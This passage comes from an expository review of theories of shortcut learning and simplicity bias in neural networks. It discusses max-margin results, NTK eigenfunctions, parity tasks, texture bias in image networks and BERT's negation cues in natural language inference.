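3. They write the trained network's predictions as a sum of these eigenfunctions.
4. They stretch one feature slightly and calculate how much the predictions change. A bigger change means that the network is more sensitive to that feature.

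In the linear network the two features always have the same sensitivity. In the ReLU network, the first feature has the greater sensitivity if

$$a_1^2\mu_1^2 > a_2^2\mu_2^2$$

where $a$ is a feature's amplification and $\mu$ is the distance of its class centres from zero. If the features are equally predictive, the more amplified one wins. If the shortcut has a predictivity of 85% and the core feature 90%, the shortcut wins once its amplification is more than 1.24 times as high.

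The condition gives the direction of the bias but not its size. The two sensitivities first differ in their ninth derivatives, so the effect could be very small near the threshold. The proof also assumes that the examples of each class lie very close together. In that limit, both features almost always have the right sign, and $\mu$ no longer measures predictivity as it did in the experiments. Hermann and colleagues call the bias an inevitable consequence of nonlinear architectures. The proof supports that only for their approximate two-layer model, though the experiments with deeper networks suggest the same bias.

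### A perfect feature that goes mostly unused

Linear models can take shortcuts too. Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, trained one on 1,000 examples with 300 inputs each. The first input was a shortcut, +10 or −10, whose sign matched the label in 90% of examples. The second input was the label itself, +1 or −1. The other 298 were random noise.

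The model could have classified every example correctly with one weight on the second input. It reached 100% accuracy on the training examples, but when the shortcut matched the label in only 10% of new examples, accuracy stayed below 40%, even after 50,000 passes through the training data. The model was right on about 90% of the new examples where the shortcut was correct and about 30% of those where the shortcut was wrong.

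Many rules can fit the training data perfectly, and the preference for the shortcut comes from which one gradient descent finds. If a linear model can classify every training example correctly, training with cross-entropy moves it towards the "max-margin" solution, the set of weights with the smallest sum of squares that still gives every example a margin of at least 1. Using the label input alone requires a weight of 1, which adds 1 to the sum. A weight of 0.1 on the shortcut gives the same margin to nine tenths of the examples and adds only 0.01.

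The shortcut is wrong on the remaining tenth of examples. Each of these has its own pattern of 298 noise values, so small weights on the noise can correct them while disturbing the other examples much less. Puli and colleagues prove that the max-margin model depends more on the shortcut than on the perfect feature if there are few enough exceptions, enough noise inputs and a large enough shortcut. This can happen even when the model has fewer weights than training examples. Relying on a shortcut and memorising the exceptions would also explain how Shah and colleagues' networks used their 95% feature.

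The theorem explains how a shortcut's early advantage can survive until the training loss is almost zero. It does not explain why a shortcut would be easier to use, because the factor of 10 is part of the set-up. Puli and colleagues chose that factor to reproduce the observation that networks usually learn shortcuts first.

Puli and colleagues' result and Hermann and colleagues' finding that linear networks are unbiased can both hold, because the datasets differ. In Hermann and colleagues' dataset the two classes overlap, so no linear rule fits every example. Cross-entropy then has a single best solution, and amplifying a feature only makes its weight smaller in proportion. When a linear rule can fit every example, as in Puli and colleagues' dataset, many rules drive the loss towards zero, and the preference for small weights favours features with larger values.

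As a remedy, Puli and colleagues propose losses that rise again once a margin passes a threshold, which pushes all the margins towards the same value. In their linear task, only a model that ignores the shortcut and the noise can give every example exactly the same margin. They report that these losses reduced shortcut learning in several vision and language tasks without needing labels for the shortcut during training.

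### Shortcuts as leading eigenfunctions

In *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, Lim, Kim and Moon (2026) argue that margins are not the only cause of shortcut learning. They study linear networks on clustered data. Most examples belong to clusters where the shortcut agrees with the label, and a few to clusters where it doesn't. Features that point towards the larger clusters have larger eigenvalues.

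Training with a squared-error loss reduces the error along each eigenfunction at a rate proportional to its eigenvalue $\lambda$. After time $t$, a fraction $e^{-\eta\lambda t}$ of the initial error remains, where $\eta$ is the learning rate. If one feature's eigenvalue is four times another's, its error has fallen to 2% of its initial value when the other's is still at 37%.

The larger clusters also have more influence on the finished network. When the cluster centres are at right angles to each other, the weight on the direction of cluster $k$ has the size

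$$w_k = \frac{\pi_k\lVert\mu_k\rVert}{v + \pi_k\lVert\mu_k\rVert^2}$$

Here $\pi_k$ is the cluster's share of the data, $\lVert\mu_k\rVert$ is the distance of its centre from zero, and $v$ is the average variance within clusters. Suppose all centres are at distance 1, two clusters hold 45% of the data each, and two hold 5% each. If $v$ is 0.5, the weights are 0.47 for the large clusters and 0.09 for the small ones. If $v$ is 0.01, they are 0.98 and 0.83. The imbalance therefore comes mostly from the variation within clusters, which Hermann and colleagues assume to be tiny in their proof.

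Lim and colleagues show that a very strong spectral decoupling penalty makes a network trained with cross-entropy approach the squared-error solution. That solution still favours the large clusters, which a preference for large margins cannot explain. But their result does not refute Puli and colleagues, whose data contain a feature that fits every label exactly. With that feature available, the squared error reaches zero only if every margin equals 1, and the solution that achieves this uses the perfect feature alone. In Lim and colleagues' clustered data, no linear rule can give every example the same margin.

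To test the idea on photographs, Lim and colleagues measured how closely different labels match the leading eigenfunctions of a pretrained ResNet-18. On CelebA and on Waterbirds, where the background tends to reveal whether a bird is a waterbird, the "shortcut label" matched the eigenfunctions better than the true label did. But they had chosen the shortcut label by looking at the network's predictions, so the test partly compares the network with itself. A cleaner test used digits with a small patch in the corner. A larger patch made the shortcut more available by their measure, as they could predict without looking at the network's answers.

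These theories mostly treat a network's features as fixed, but real networks learn new ones. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026) addresses feature learning with an XOR task, where the label depends on whether two inputs agree. Neither input predicts the label by itself, so the network has to learn their combination. The paper proves that training prioritises a simple linear cue over this combination, and that a number of examples sufficient to learn XOR alone is not enough when the cue is present.

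Other recent theories make a different simplification. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) assumes that separate sets of weights process the core and the spurious features. *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (Li, Gai and Zhang, 2026) similarly assumes two subnetworks. These assumptions make the mathematics easier but rule out units that respond to both features, which a real network may well have.

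Li and colleagues' experiments also show that an early preference need not last. A network trained on coloured digits learned colour first, but shape became dominant later. Random noise in the images increased the shortcut bias, and smaller training batches reduced it. The effect of noise would fit Puli and colleagues' account, since noise gives a network more details it can use to memorise exceptions. But noise also makes the digits harder to read, which could fully explain the effect.

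### When the simple rule is the right one

A preference for simple rules may also partly explain why neural networks work at all. Large networks can fit a training set with entirely random labels, so they could also memorise ordinary training sets. *Simplicity Bias Leads to Amplified Performance Disparities* (2022) notes that researchers often present simplicity bias as a useful Occam's razor for this reason. Training that reversed the bias might replace shortcuts with memorisation.

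Paren gives a clear example of the benefit. In the parity task, the label of a string of bits depends on whether an unknown half of the bits contains an odd number of ones. After training on 8,000 of the 65,536 possible 16-bit strings, both a transformer and a multilayer perceptron classified new strings perfectly. Memorising the 8,000 answers would have fitted the training data equally well but would not have helped classify the rest.

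The task also lets Paren set exact levels of predictivity, by changing some labels at random, and of availability, by making the string longer. The transformer coped better than the perceptron with wrong labels but worse with long strings. The two networks were not closely matched, since the transformer had about 35 times as many parameters and different training settings. The pattern still suggests that a strong preference for simple rules protects a network from noise while making complicated features harder to learn.

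More data often changed which feature the networks learned to use. When each input had two parity features, both the perceptron and the transformer always learned to use the more predictive one if they had at least 80,000 examples. In a harder test, the input had five short features, each with a predictivity of 60%, and one longer feature that was always right. With 8,000 examples, both networks struggled to use the perfect feature when it had ten or more bits, unless the short features had only two bits each. With unlimited new examples, the perceptron improved, but the transformer often did worse.

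Pezeshki and colleagues accept that gradient starvation can help when the dominant feature remains reliable, because it keeps the network from fitting weaker and possibly accidental patterns. They illustrate the opposite case with a book of chess games that marks each best move with a red arrow. A network can fit the whole book by learning the arrows. In their view, the problem is that training then does nothing to make the network learn chess, not that the arrows are harmful in themselves.

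*Simplicity Bias Leads to Amplified Performance Disparities* reports that simplicity bias can harm accuracy for some groups even when the groups are equally common and there is no obvious shortcut, because one group is more complex for the model than another.

### From artificial features to fur and negation

For images, the best-supported prediction is that a cue's area affects how much a network relies on it. ImageNet-trained networks followed texture less when researchers removed it from the background of conflict images. This shows that trained networks respond to the amount of texture in an image. But the experiments changed only the test images, so they don't show that the amount of texture in the training photographs taught the networks to prefer it.

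Hermann and colleagues came closer to testing this with Waterbirds. As the background became more predictive in the training images, their ResNet-18 relied on it more than the optimal classifier would. Making the bird larger, or removing patches or colour from the background, improved accuracy on birds in front of the wrong background. This supports the theory for backgrounds in realistic photographs. A comparable experiment on texture would vary the area and contrast of fur in the training images while keeping the fur equally predictive.

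The evidence on depth is mixed. The theory's artificial tasks suggest that deeper networks should rely more on the easier cue, and AlexNet had a higher shape bias than the deeper ResNet-50. But Kim and colleagues measured a higher shape bias for ResNet-152 than for ResNet-50. These networks differ in more than depth, and texture may not always be the easier cue, since AlexNet learned large letters more easily than small ones.

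Gradient starvation in its strongest form would leave a network with no features for shape. Linear classifiers could recover much of the shape information from networks that favoured texture, so any starvation was incomplete. For these networks, a theory of how much weight training gives to each learned feature may be more useful than one in which the network never learns shape features.

The theory applies to telltale words mostly by analogy, though the analogy is close. A classifier can use "nobody" as a linear feature by adding a little evidence for contradiction whenever the word appears. But the actual relation between two sentences often depends on a combination of words. "The man is asleep" and "The man is not asleep" contradict each other, but the contradiction disappears if both sentences contain "not" or neither does. This is an XOR of two negations, and the theory predicts that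 a network will learn the single-word cue first.

The proofs describe networks that start from random weights, but BERT's pretraining may already have made some combinations of words easy to extract. The theories also tend to describe one typical outcome, while copies of BERT that differed only in their random seeds varied widely on HANS. Puli and colleagues showed that controlling margins can help on language tasks, but this doesn't confirm the cause they proposed.

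The role of memorised exceptions would be easier to check. Of the MultiNLI training pairs that break the lexical overlap rule, 128 cannot be solved with the missing-negation shortcut. If BERT fits these by memorising them, it should label them correctly but fail on new pairs of the same kind. If it gets both wrong, it has not fitted the exceptions, and there must be another explanation, perhaps their rarity.
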